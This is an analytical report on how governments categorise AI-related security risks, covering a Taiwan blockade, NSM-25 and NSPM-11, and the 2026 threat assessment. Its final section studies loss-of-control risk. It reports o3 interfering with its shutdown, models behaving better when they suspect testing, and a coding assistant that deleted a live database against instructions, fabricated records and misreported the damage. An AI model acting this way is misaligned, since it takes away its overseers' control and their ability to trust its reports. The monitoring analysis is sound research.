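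Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops when electricity falls to 20% of its normal level. That is partly a political judgement. The government could in principle keep TSMC's factories running by giving them about 40% of the remaining power, but CSIS estimates that emergency services would need all of it, and few governments would put the factories first. At 35% of normal electricity, the government would face a dilemma. A blockade could also keep out the gases and chemicals that the factories need, however much electricity they had.

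Estimates of how much advanced processor manufacturing the world would lose differ. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts 92% of leading-edge processor manufacturing in Taiwan, using a source from 2021. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Taiwan 62% of the most advanced processors. The two probably define "advanced" differently. Factories elsewhere would help less than either figure suggests, because Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. But chips already in American data centers would keep working, so the world's compute would mostly stop growing rather than disappear.

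The effect on AI models is less certain. Researchers often measure AI progress by the "time horizon", the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theoretical model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every six months, it would then double every twelve. The calculation rests on an assumption the paper describes as contestable, that AI can't speed up its own improvement through better software alone. Taken literally, the theoretical model also implies that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. That is hard to believe for the first year or two, when researchers could still find better uses for their existing chips.

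A slowdown would affect some countries more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's, and a blockade that stopped the factories would presumably do the same. China seems to be preparing for this. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad. China would still suffer some damage, because its developers also use Nvidia chips that TSMC makes.

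The claim that access to AI models can affect alliances rests on one precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and that almost every other state reaches such models over the internet. The American government's directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 ended access to that model within days, faster than any government could buy a replacement. An ally could therefore lose its best tools for cyberdefense while still facing attackers whose models are nearly as good. The precedent shows that a sudden loss of access is possible, but not that Washington would ration AI during a blockade.

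The last link in the sequence leads back to power. In the games, merchant ships unload in Japan, and American and Taiwanese ships carry the cargo onward through Japanese waters. A panelist at CSIS from the think tank Defense Priorities doubted that a coalition would be easy to build, since even Japan might decide that the dispute did not concern it. Without Japan, much less fuel would arrive, and the sequence would repeat from a worse starting point.

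If a blockade began and each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance of occurring. An assessor should therefore be more confident about the electricity than about the alliances. The sequence also leaves out the worst outcome, a large-scale war in which a shortage of AI chips would be a minor concern. Cancian and Heginbotham warn in *Lights Out?* that any blockade creates pressure to escalate and could lead to such a war.

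### Graphs, matrices and pathways

A dependency graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever relies on it, which makes it especially good at revealing loops. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes an important one. AI is becoming essential to managing the American electric grid, while AI itself needs power, data centers, water and telecommunications. The typical five-domain list contains only half of this loop, because it treats electricity as something AI uses. If a utility relied on an AI model to restore power after an outage, and the outage had shut down the data center running the model, neither the grid nor the model could restart without the other.

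The Carnegie researchers compare utilities' adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to decades of cyberattacks. They expect AI to replace some of the workers who could otherwise step in when it fails. They also note that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, so a fault at one of them could cause failures at many utilities. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before the systems become too expensive to change. This advice is sensible, but few people know enough to map the dependencies. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping and stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI, partly because the possible extent of a failure is not well understood.

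A graph of five domains has 20 possible arrows, since each domain could affect the four others. Each arrow also needs a note on how quickly harm would travel along it and what could block it. An arrow from Qatar's gas fields to TSMC would have been correct in March 2026, but it would have alarmed anyone who didn't know about helium recycling.

Forecasters have used cross-impact matrices since the 1960s to estimate how events affect one another. Each row is an event that might happen, each column is an event it could affect, and each cell is a number for how much the first would change the chance of the second. Some of these numbers are negative. For example, if new chips stopped arriving from Taiwan, American companies would have fewer servers to connect, so a shortage of electricity would matter less. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had already said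 the bottleneck was chips rather than power, though his company sells chips.

The instructions for filling in the cells have to say whether a cell measures how much one failure causes the other or how often the two occur together. Suppose alliances and compute each have a 10% chance of disruption in a given year, and an expert says that a failure of alliances would raise the chance of a compute failure to 60%. If the cells measure how often the failures occur together, both fail in 6% of years, so alliances must also fail in 60% of the years when compute does. Another expert, asked separately about the reverse cell, might say 20%. Both estimates can be right only if the cells measure how much one failure causes the other.

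The work also grows quickly, because each pair of categories needs two cells. The 137 elements of the Cambridge framework would need 18,632 cells. Even a complete matrix covers only pairs, while five domains can fail in 26 combinations of two or more, and the MIT repository's 24 subdomains can fail in more than 16 million.

A scenario pathway traces in detail how one hazard could lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack, and the consequences might include damaged infrastructure, broken supply chains and international conflict. A flowchart of the steps between them shows where a safeguard could work. For example, a developer could limit the model's abilities near the start of the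 pathway, or a utility could prepare to limit the damage near the end.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether the risk develops linearly or involves feedback, and whether it is a side effect of an earlier harm. These dimensions help an assessor choose a method. Ordinary risk management may be enough for a linear risk, while one that involves feedback calls for methods designed for whole systems.

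The pathway for geopolitical risk is the least useful. Its hazard is an unstable international situation, and its event "could be triggered by any event", so an analyst has no specific event to watch for. Chin acknowledges that the paper covers only one scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities. Chin also analyzes the risks separately, but mentions that several could combine in a "polycrisis", for example if an AI race led to a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

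Pathways are the easiest of the three tools to explain because they read like stories. They still require a great deal of judgement, mostly in choosing which pathway to describe. Harm could pass through five domains in 120 orders, and a detailed account of one order may make it seem more likely than the other 119.

### An Australian argument against ranking

In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (2026), Coyne, Bassi and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argue that interactions between threats now matter as much as the threats themselves. Conventional methods rank individual threats and give the most attention to those at the top. The researchers say these methods "produce lists, not pathways", and so miss moderate problems that become overwhelming in combination. They describe modern risk as continuous, concurrent and cascading, meaning that pressure never stops,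 several kinds arrive at once, and each can set off others.

The researchers cite NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack aimed at Ukraine that spread through company networks and disrupted shipping and manufacturing around the world. An analyst ranking threats to shipping would have had little reason to list malicious software in Ukraine. The researchers want a small team within Australia's Office of National Intelligence to map such connections and brief senior ministers every quarter. They also want national exercises to include several emergencies at once.

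The argument is convincing about what ranked lists omit, but it offers less evidence that mapping connections would prevent surprises. In some of its examples, including the September 11 attacks, agencies failed to combine information they already had, and a better diagram might not have helped. The researchers also propose an "integration-lag index" to track how far decisions trail behind events, but they don't say how to calculate it.

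### Adding common causes to a short list

People who prefer simple lists can reply that these are much easier to maintain and explain. A team can revise five ratings whenever the evidence changes, but in a 20-cell matrix, a change in one domain can require up to eight new judgements, four for its effects on the other domains and four for their effects on it. Since a rating of AI hacking can go out of date within months, part of a large matrix would usually be out of date. Ministers can also remember five ratings and question any that seem wrong, but few could find a mistaken arrow among hundreds. Even the ASPI researchers accept that governments with limited money must set priorities, and object only to treating a single ranked list as a complete picture.

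Most assessors should probably keep the list of domains and add a few common causes to it. In the worked example, six numbers are enough to calculate every figure in the table, one for the 8% event and a 2.2% rating for the remaining risk in each of the five domains. Five ratings and a full matrix would take 25 numbers. Six are enough because the example has only one common cause and no other links between domains. A real assessment might need separate lines for a blockade of Taiwan, a war in the Gulf and a failure at a major cloud company, and a pathway for whichever seems most serious.

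Epoch AI's assessment of the Hormuz crisis shows how simple such an entry can be. Its main table has five rows, each covering a part of the industry, such as Asian chip factories, American data centers or Gulf investment. Each row lists how the war could disrupt that part, the risk that it would, and how much that part matters to AI. Epoch AI rated the chip factories critically important but at low risk, and Gulf investment less important but at high risk.

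## How governments use the categories

A government has to make somebody responsible for each category of risk, while a research group such as Epoch AI can publish a table of risks and leave readers to act on it. Officials put an agency in charge of a category, the agency reports on it by a set date, and ministers use the report to justify spending, export controls or new rules. If no agency is responsible for a threat, it may never lead to any of these measures, even if it is rated highly.

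*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) laid out most of this sequence for nuclear and radiological risks that AI models could create or worsen. The Department of Energy had to test a leading model within 30 days of receiving it and report to the president at least once a year. Each report had to summarize the results, recommend whether to take corrective action, and state how adequate the testing methods were. The statement about testing methods is especially useful because it helps the president judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

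### The list of critical nodes

The same memorandum, known as NSM-25, gave a broader task to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Within 180 days (by April 22, 2025), ODNI had to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways that foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Several agencies then had to continually reduce those risks, as far as the law allowed.

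A node is a point that other parts of the supply chain depend on, such as a plant that packages AI chips. Pairing each node with plausible routes of attack is a good design because officials learn what to protect and from what. But the order covered only foreign actors, so it left out causes such as a storm that closes the plant, even though a second plant would help against both.

Biden also ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry. Its suggested headings, which come close to the typical five-domain list, were chipmaking, capital, skilled workers, computing resources and the electricity they need, and organizations with enough money and data to build leading models. The president's chief economic adviser led the assessment, which probably explains why the headings include capital but not alliances.

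### What replaced it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, justifies the change by claiming that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The table sorts some of the main tasks in the two memorandums into the five domains.

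| Domain | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 (public text) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Assess computing resources as a source of American advantage | Plan security agencies' access to advanced computing |
| Electric power | Assess AI's electricity needs; speed up permits for power plants and lines | No task |
| Models | Test leading models for dangerous abilities, including cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear ones | Write standard tests for national security AI; help companies resist distillation |
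| Alliances | Study joint development of AI with selected allies | Plan how to share findings about foreign AI with allies |
| Supply chains | List critical nodes and plausible ways to disrupt them | Analyze foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States |

NSPM-11 ended the order to maintain a node list. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its public text contains no equivalent order. If ODNI had already finished a list, agencies may still use it, but nobody has a published duty to update it. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due September 3, that could include a similar task. Without updates, a list would soon become unreliable. One from April 2025 could easily have missed Qatari helium and Gulf data centers, both of which became important within a year.

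The closest public replacement is an order to the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. The memorandum defines the "AI technology stack" to be covered as hardware and related infrastructure, data, models, security measures and applications, which leaves out electricity and raw materials. It also differs in starting from foreign threats. An analyst looking for threatening technology will study Huawei's next chip, but has less reason to study a packaging plant in Taiwan that poses no threat but whose loss would do great harm.

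The purpose of testing also changed. Under NSM-25, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British one, was to find out what harm a model could do or help people do. Under NSPM-11, security agencies mainly need to know whether the AI they use is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at helping terrorists.

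In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, emphasizes that the new approach brings testing into the security agencies, whereas Biden relied on voluntary tests at a civilian standards body. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Biden's NSM-25 also assigned classified tests to the NSA and the Department of Energy. Horowitz is probably right about the rules for commanders, but the list of threats that must be assessed changed a good deal more.

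NSPM-11 also puts much more emphasis on the danger from the government's own suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen connects this to a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The same label can therefore cover a tampered circuit board from China and an American developer's contract terms, although the two problems have little in common. Horowitz questions how the United States would benefit from losing a leading AI company's technology. The question is fair, because ending a contract causes the same loss of access that the rule is meant to prevent.

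### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

A statute requires U.S. intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) lists AI under "Technological Challenges", next to quantum computing. The section is about a page long. It calls AI a defining technology of the century, names China as the most capable competitor, and reports that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. It also states that people must keep control of the machines. Of the five domains, it deals mainly with compute and supply chains, noting that only a few regions make advanced chips. It does not mention electricity for data centers, stolen weights or distillation.

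Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI in the assessment as a factor in the other threats rather than a separate threat. This description fits the assessment's AI section, which mentions weapons design, cyber operations, intelligence analysis and uncrewed vehicles, but it fits the other sections less well. The military section briefly mentions AI as an aid to surveillance and targeting, and the overview of China mentions Beijing's efforts to rely less on American technology. The sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) had warned of AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

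Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, made the connection to hacking more clearly when she presented the report to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She cited an extortion operation in August 2025, in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One called the operation "China-run", but her published statement attributes it only to "cyber actors". An analyst who sorts threats by actor would classify the operation differently depending on which account they used.

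For an assessment to cover AI throughout, the specialists on each subject have to consider what AI changes. Judging by the public sections on cyber threats and weapons, the specialists on those subjects either did not do this or kept their conclusions classified.

Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the agencies for connecting AI and quantum computing to the defense of critical infrastructure. They think the agencies hedge on more pressing matters, including specific ongoing cyber operations and the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* similarly criticizes the agencies for not naming Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking operations.

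*Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, an OODA Loop opinion piece, responds that critics have an almost yearly ritual of calling the assessment too vague, too cautious or not alarmist enough. Some caution is reasonable in a public document, which may have to protect sources. But American officials had publicly described Volt Typhoon two years earlier, so secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out its name.

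### Elections and climate

The largest change since 2024 is the disappearance of election interference and disinformation from the report's discussion of AI. The 2024 report's section on digital authoritarianism said that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations, that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes, and that both might try to influence that year's American elections. TIME reported that the director at the time, Avril Haines, called the threat from misuse of AI "particularly potent" because more than 60 countries were voting. In 2026 Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in any of this in the report or at the hearing.

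The omission went beyond AI. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) notes that foreign threats to American elections were missing for the first time in nearly a decade. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she was saying there was no such threat to the midterms. She replied that the report "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. She had already told the committee that the report's structure followed the president's National Security Strategy.

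Landay, reporting the same testimony for Reuters, wrote that the agencies had identified no foreign threat to the elections. That would mean analysts had looked for a threat and found none, whereas Gabbard's reply about priorities could mean they had found one and ranked it low. Readers can't tell which is true, because the assessment gives no rating or level of confidence for a threat it leaves out. Warner thought the intelligence community was "no longer being allowed to speak honestly about it". He is a political opponent of the administration, but he was right that leaving out a threat doesn't show that it has gone away.

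Climate change was also missing from the report. Asia Times reports that Senator Angus King asked who had removed it after it had appeared in each of the previous 11 reports. Gabbard did not say who, but answered that she had focused on the most extreme and critical direct threats to national security. The report's foreword similarly warns against treating every problem in the world as equally important to the United States. This argument has some merit, since a list that includes everything is little help in setting priorities.

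### European, Chinese and British categories

In its 2023 strategy, the European Union listed four kinds of economic risk: risks to supply chains, to critical infrastructure and to the security of its technology, and the risk of countries using economic dependence as a weapon. Later that year, according to Bruegel, the European Commission identified ten critical technology areas, including AI and advanced semiconductors, for joint risk assessments with member states.

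In December 2025 the European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) reorganized economic security into six high-risk areas: strategic dependencies, inward investment, defense and other critical industries, critical technologies, sensitive data, and critical infrastructure. HSF Kramer's *Latest developments in EU economic security policy* (2025) describes the new approach as proactive and systematic use of the EU's existing powers. The categories suit that purpose because several match an existing power, such as the screening of foreign investments. They are less suitable for counting threats, because a shortage of AI chips would fit at least three of them. Kroet's *Chips, energy industry want clarity on EU's economic security strategy* (2025) reports that representatives of the chip and energy industries wanted more stability and clarity.

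China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, is guidance rather than law. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and poisoned data, from risks that arise when people use it and from wider effects on society. It pairs the risks with technical safeguards and other measures, so a developer can look up a category and find ways to address it.

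The British government's National Risk Register mostly lists emergencies. In the 2025 edition, assessors describe a reasonable worst case for each one and place it on a matrix of likelihood and impact. One entry covers cyberattacks on the electricity system, whether or not the attackers use AI. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that changes other risks, and published a separate analysis of such risks in July 2025.

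| Scheme | Dividing principle | Place of AI | What a category leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Annual Threat Assessment | Mixed: homeland, technology, type of threat, region | Its own heading | Testimony to Congress |
| EU economic security | Area that needs protection | One critical technology among several | Use of trade, investment and industrial powers |
| Chinese framework | Source of the risk | The whole subject | Technical safeguards and guidance |
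| UK National Risk Register | Type of emergency | Mainly in a separate analysis | Emergency planning |

The British approach avoids counting the same attack under both "AI" and "electricity". The drawback is that a single improvement in AI should change many entries. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy test, the likelihood of every cyberattack in the register warranted review, and someone had to be responsible for starting that review.

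### A protection in one scheme, a threat in another

American officials treat controls on chip exports as a way to protect national security. The Chinese framework classifies the same controls as a supply chain risk, describing them as measures by which certain countries obstruct the global AI industry and could cut off chips, software and tools. These descriptions are compatible, and a good Chinese analysis of AI risks would include the controls.

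Europe likewise treats Chinese export controls as a threat. Beijing justifies its limits on rare earth exports on national security grounds, while Euronews (2025) reports that they put European carmakers, technology companies and defense firms at risk. The European Commission includes the "weaponisation of dependencies" in its short list of threats, but it also wants to identify areas where other countries depend on the EU. The obvious example is lithography, where China can't buy Dutch machines and would count Europe's strength as a threat.

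Friendly countries can appear on each other's lists as well. The Commission's first example of economic pressure is "disruptive tariffs".

 The European Commission names no country, but the United States had raised tariffs on European goods earlier that year.

The American assessment describes how China tries to keep the United States dependent on its critical minerals while reducing its own dependence on American chips and AI. The second aim is much like what Washington hopes to achieve through Pax Silica.

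Two governments' lists can't be merged by adding up the entries. A list that contains only foreign actions can also leave out the reasons for them. The 2024 American report acknowledged that adversaries often interpret American efforts at deterrence as attempts to contain or weaken them. An analyst who records a Chinese export ban but not the American rule that came before it will find such bans harder to predict. Listing each of a government's own controls with the most likely retaliation would help.

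### Is AI critical infrastructure?

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with one or more lead agencies that work with its companies. ARI wants AI to become another sector, while the American Security Project has a narrower proposal about data centers.

The best argument for ARI's version is that the parts of AI it covers, from chipmaking to customer services, depend on one another. A chip shortage delays data centers, and a failed data center interrupts services in hospitals and banks. An agency that saw the whole sequence could notice problems that separate agencies would miss. The boundary is still a problem, because it could include much of the software industry and part of the grid.

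Data centers are easier to define. Their operators have no general duty to report intrusions, and a designation could help close that gap. Britain set a precedent in September 2024 when it made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure. But a sector limited to data centers would do little to prevent the theft of a model's weights through a developer's office network.

Both proposals would overlap with the work of existing agencies. The Department of Energy already leads on electricity, the Environmental Protection Agency on water, and the Department of Homeland Security on communications and information technology. The Commerce Department administers chip controls. A new sector would not remove any of these duties, so a data center operator might have one more agency to deal with.

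NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships that help companies secure advanced AI, including their data centers. It calls for agencies to coordinate these contacts "when practicable". The Department of Homeland Security is not among the four, but it coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure in general, so a company that found an intruder could reasonably call any of five agencies.

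Designation would be worthwhile if it gave companies a single contact and required them to report serious intrusions. That requirement would probably need a new law, because designation mostly organizes voluntary cooperation. Starting with data centers seems wiser than starting with all of AI, since officials could see whether this worked before extending it.

The meaning of "critical" depends on which government list uses it. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that the White House has removed data centers from its list of critical technologies. That list serves a different purpose from the list of critical infrastructure sectors, so a government could leave data centers off the first and add them to the second without contradicting itself.

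### Owners and political priorities

A government can weaken the office responsible for a category of threat before it drops the category. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) reports that intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard gutted the office covering climate and the environment in 2025, the year before the subject disappeared from the threat assessment. Gabbard had accused the office of pursuing a political agenda. Before election threats disappeared from the assessment, the government had made cuts at CISA, and the center that tracks foreign influence operations had no chief.

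These cases fit the idea that agencies assess a threat poorly when nobody is responsible for it. They don't prove it, because the same administration weakened the offices and approved the report, and it might have dropped the subjects even if the offices had been intact. The cuts still matter because a new director could restore a heading in the next edition, but would need much longer to rebuild a team that could write something useful under it.

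Presidents of both parties have selected categories politically, including harms that their own supporters worried about. Biden's memorandum asked for tests to cover discrimination and bias as well as weapons, and tied permits for AI infrastructure to climate goals. Trump's memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias. Elected leaders are entitled to set priorities, but this kind of selection makes a change in the categories weak evidence that the danger has changed.

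Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, including independent evaluation and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Laws last longer than memorandums but are slower to change, which is a disadvantage when a model can make a test obsolete within months. Giving every threat a single owner also has limits. NSM-25 warned against confining AI to one "institutional silo" because AI affects almost every area of national security.

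Congress could instead let the agencies choose the headings, but require them to name a lead office for each one and explain why any heading from the previous year was dropped. The explanation could be as short as "assessed and judged low" or "not assessed this year". Under this rule, Gabbard would have had to give one of those explanations for dropping election interference before the hearing.

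## What the categories leave out

Requiring agencies to explain why they dropped a heading does not help with threats that never had one. Analysts usually ask what an enemy could do to each of the five typical domains, which leaves out dangers that no enemy causes, including some that a government creates for itself.

### Threats without an adversary

Suppose a ministry's AI system starts acting against its instructions and the staff can't stop it. The chips and power supply are working, nobody has stolen the model, and every ally has kept its promises. An assessor who checked the five domains one by one might find nothing wrong. RAND's formula would also miss the problem, because without an attacker the threat is zero, which makes the risk zero however bad the consequences. The assessor could replace "attack" with "failure" in the formula, but would then need to know how often such failures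 happen, and there is no record of serious cases to count.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) distinguishes between compromised and misaligned AI systems. A system is compromised if an adversary has tampered with it, and misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Misalignment can arise from training alone. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which during training was indistinguishable from learning to reach the coin.

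Vetting staff and keeping out intruders make compromise less likely but do nothing about misalignment. Some of the same tools can detect both, since a compromised system and a misaligned one may behave alike. CNAS also points out that greater capability usually helps an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one more dangerous. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will find more of them. An assessor who rates the models domain only by how capable a country's models are would count the more capable version as an improvement.

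Good test results are also less reassuring for AI models than for ordinary software, because there is evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this suspicion more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. However, CNAS acknowledges that the worst behavior so far has come from contrived experiments rather than everyday use.

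CNAS is most concerned about two situations that may be impossible to reverse. A model might copy itself to computers its operators don't control, or a model that helps build its successors might pass on its faults. CNAS wrote in March 2026 that self-copying had not been a pressing concern in 2025, because models lacked the necessary hacking skills and autonomy. That reason is now much weaker, since two models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. But they were following instructions, so their success is not evidence that a model would try to escape.

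### Warning signs for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose monitoring this danger with a method intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts listed the preparations an enemy would have to make before attacking, such as moving troops, and watched for them. The proposal, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven behaviors to watch for in AI systems.

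| Indicator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Seeking access, permissions or help beyond what operators allow |
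| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing an unintended goal, as in the coin experiment |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becoming less safe after release |

The researchers distinguish an indicator, which is a behavior that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, resistance to shutdown is an indicator, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials is an indication.

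The American military defines an indicator as information about the intention or capability of an adversary. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drop the adversary from this definition and refer only to the behavior of AI systems. This mostly avoids the argument over whether a machine can have intentions, although "scheming" is hard to define without them.

They also propose six warning levels. At level 0 there are no indications anywhere, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 covers widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, human controls have failed and attempts at correction don't work.

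The researchers don't say which level applies now, and one of their examples shows how hard it would be to agree on one. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. The researchers call the incident isolated, which suggests level 2. But they also link it to three indicators, and it involved concealment and real harm, all of which appear in their description of level 4. The scale needs a rule for how many of a level's conditions an incident must meet.

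The taxonomy has three acknowledged limits. Loss of control might develop in a way nobody has foreseen, dangerous systems might already be in wide use by level 4, and AI might act too quickly for people to respond. A further difficulty is that nobody has observed the lead-up to a large-scale loss of control, so nobody knows which behaviors would come first. Cold War analysts, by contrast, knew roughly what an army had to do before it invaded.

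All seven indicators have also already appeared in experiments or in use, so the presence of one is a weak warning. Suppose a behavior occurs in 90% of the months before a serious loss of control and in 30% of other months. If 1% of months precede such a loss, seeing the behavior raises its estimated chance from 1% to only about 3%. Analysts would learn more from changes in how often a behavior occurs and how serious it is, which the higher warning levels partly reflect.

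Some of the evidence looks more like ordinary unreliability. The researchers classify security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found them in about 12% of the code across more than 7,700 files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and a warning system that counts every such flaw will raise many false alarms.

The list by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also omits what people do, because all seven indicators describe AI systems. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. If an immigration office let AI recommend visa decisions and its staff gradually stopped checking the recommendations, none of the seven indicators would necessarily appear. An assessor could add an indicator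 for the share of recommendations that someone reviews and how long each review takes.

### DeepSeek and technological surprise

Some threats fit a category and still take governments by surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define such a surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. In Pearl Harbor and other classic surprises, a perpetrator meant to catch someone off guard, but a technology can have this effect without anyone intending it. The definition is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because it depends partly on how policymakers react.

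The paper's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, which published the paper, signs of R1 had been visible for months in Chinese research papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, and they blame a lack of regular contact between the two groups. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, however, reports that many leading AI developers were surprised too.

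Inattention is a better explanation for this than a missing category, because any list with a heading for models had a place for DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media had been writing admiring profiles of the company since 2023, while American intelligence agencies still devoted most of their resources to traditional threats. Fist similarly testified to Congress that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known.

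Officials had even received a fairly good estimate of the American lead. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and others it believed it was four to six months ahead. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. OpenAI may have been counting unreleased models, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the timing was less surprising than a Chinese company managing it with restricted access to chips.

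The division into domains may have contributed to that part of the surprise. A compute analyst could correctly report that China was short of advanced chips, and a models analyst could correctly report that DeepSeek was publishing good research. The mistake was assuming that the shortage would hold the research back, and neither analyst was responsible for checking that assumption. DeepSeek's engineers got around much of the shortage by tailoring their software to the chips they had. Engineers had known this technique for decades but had used it less as computing became cheaper.

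The signs can also seem more obvious than they were. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese policy, since its home city of Hangzhou offers AI developers up to $34 million a year toward computing costs. But that search would have turned up many other companies. Judging whether analysts should have singled out DeepSeek requires knowing how many equally promising companies did not succeed.

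### Does the list assume a race?

A list of domains can easily turn into a ranking of countries, because one country can have more compute, power or allies than another. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that AI competition has no single finish line. The United States and China are competing to build the best models and computing infrastructure, to get other countries to adopt their technology, and to use AI in factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in another, so each country may end up ahead in different areas.

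This is a better argument against combining domain scores than against having domains, since Kahl needs domains to make it. But it does show that the typical list has no obvious place for how well a country uses AI.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that knowledge about AI spreads so fast that a leader often helps its competitors catch up. For example, once OpenAI's o1 showed that its approach worked, other companies knew where to direct their own research. On this view, the only lasting victory would be to disable a rival permanently, and few people who talk about winning the race openly propose that.

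Arbel and Tokson's argument is stronger for models than for physical technology. They acknowledge that leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The main dispute about models is whether AI will be able to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, partly because hardware and electricity would still be bottlenecks. An assessor who thinks it likely has much more reason to treat the competition as a race.

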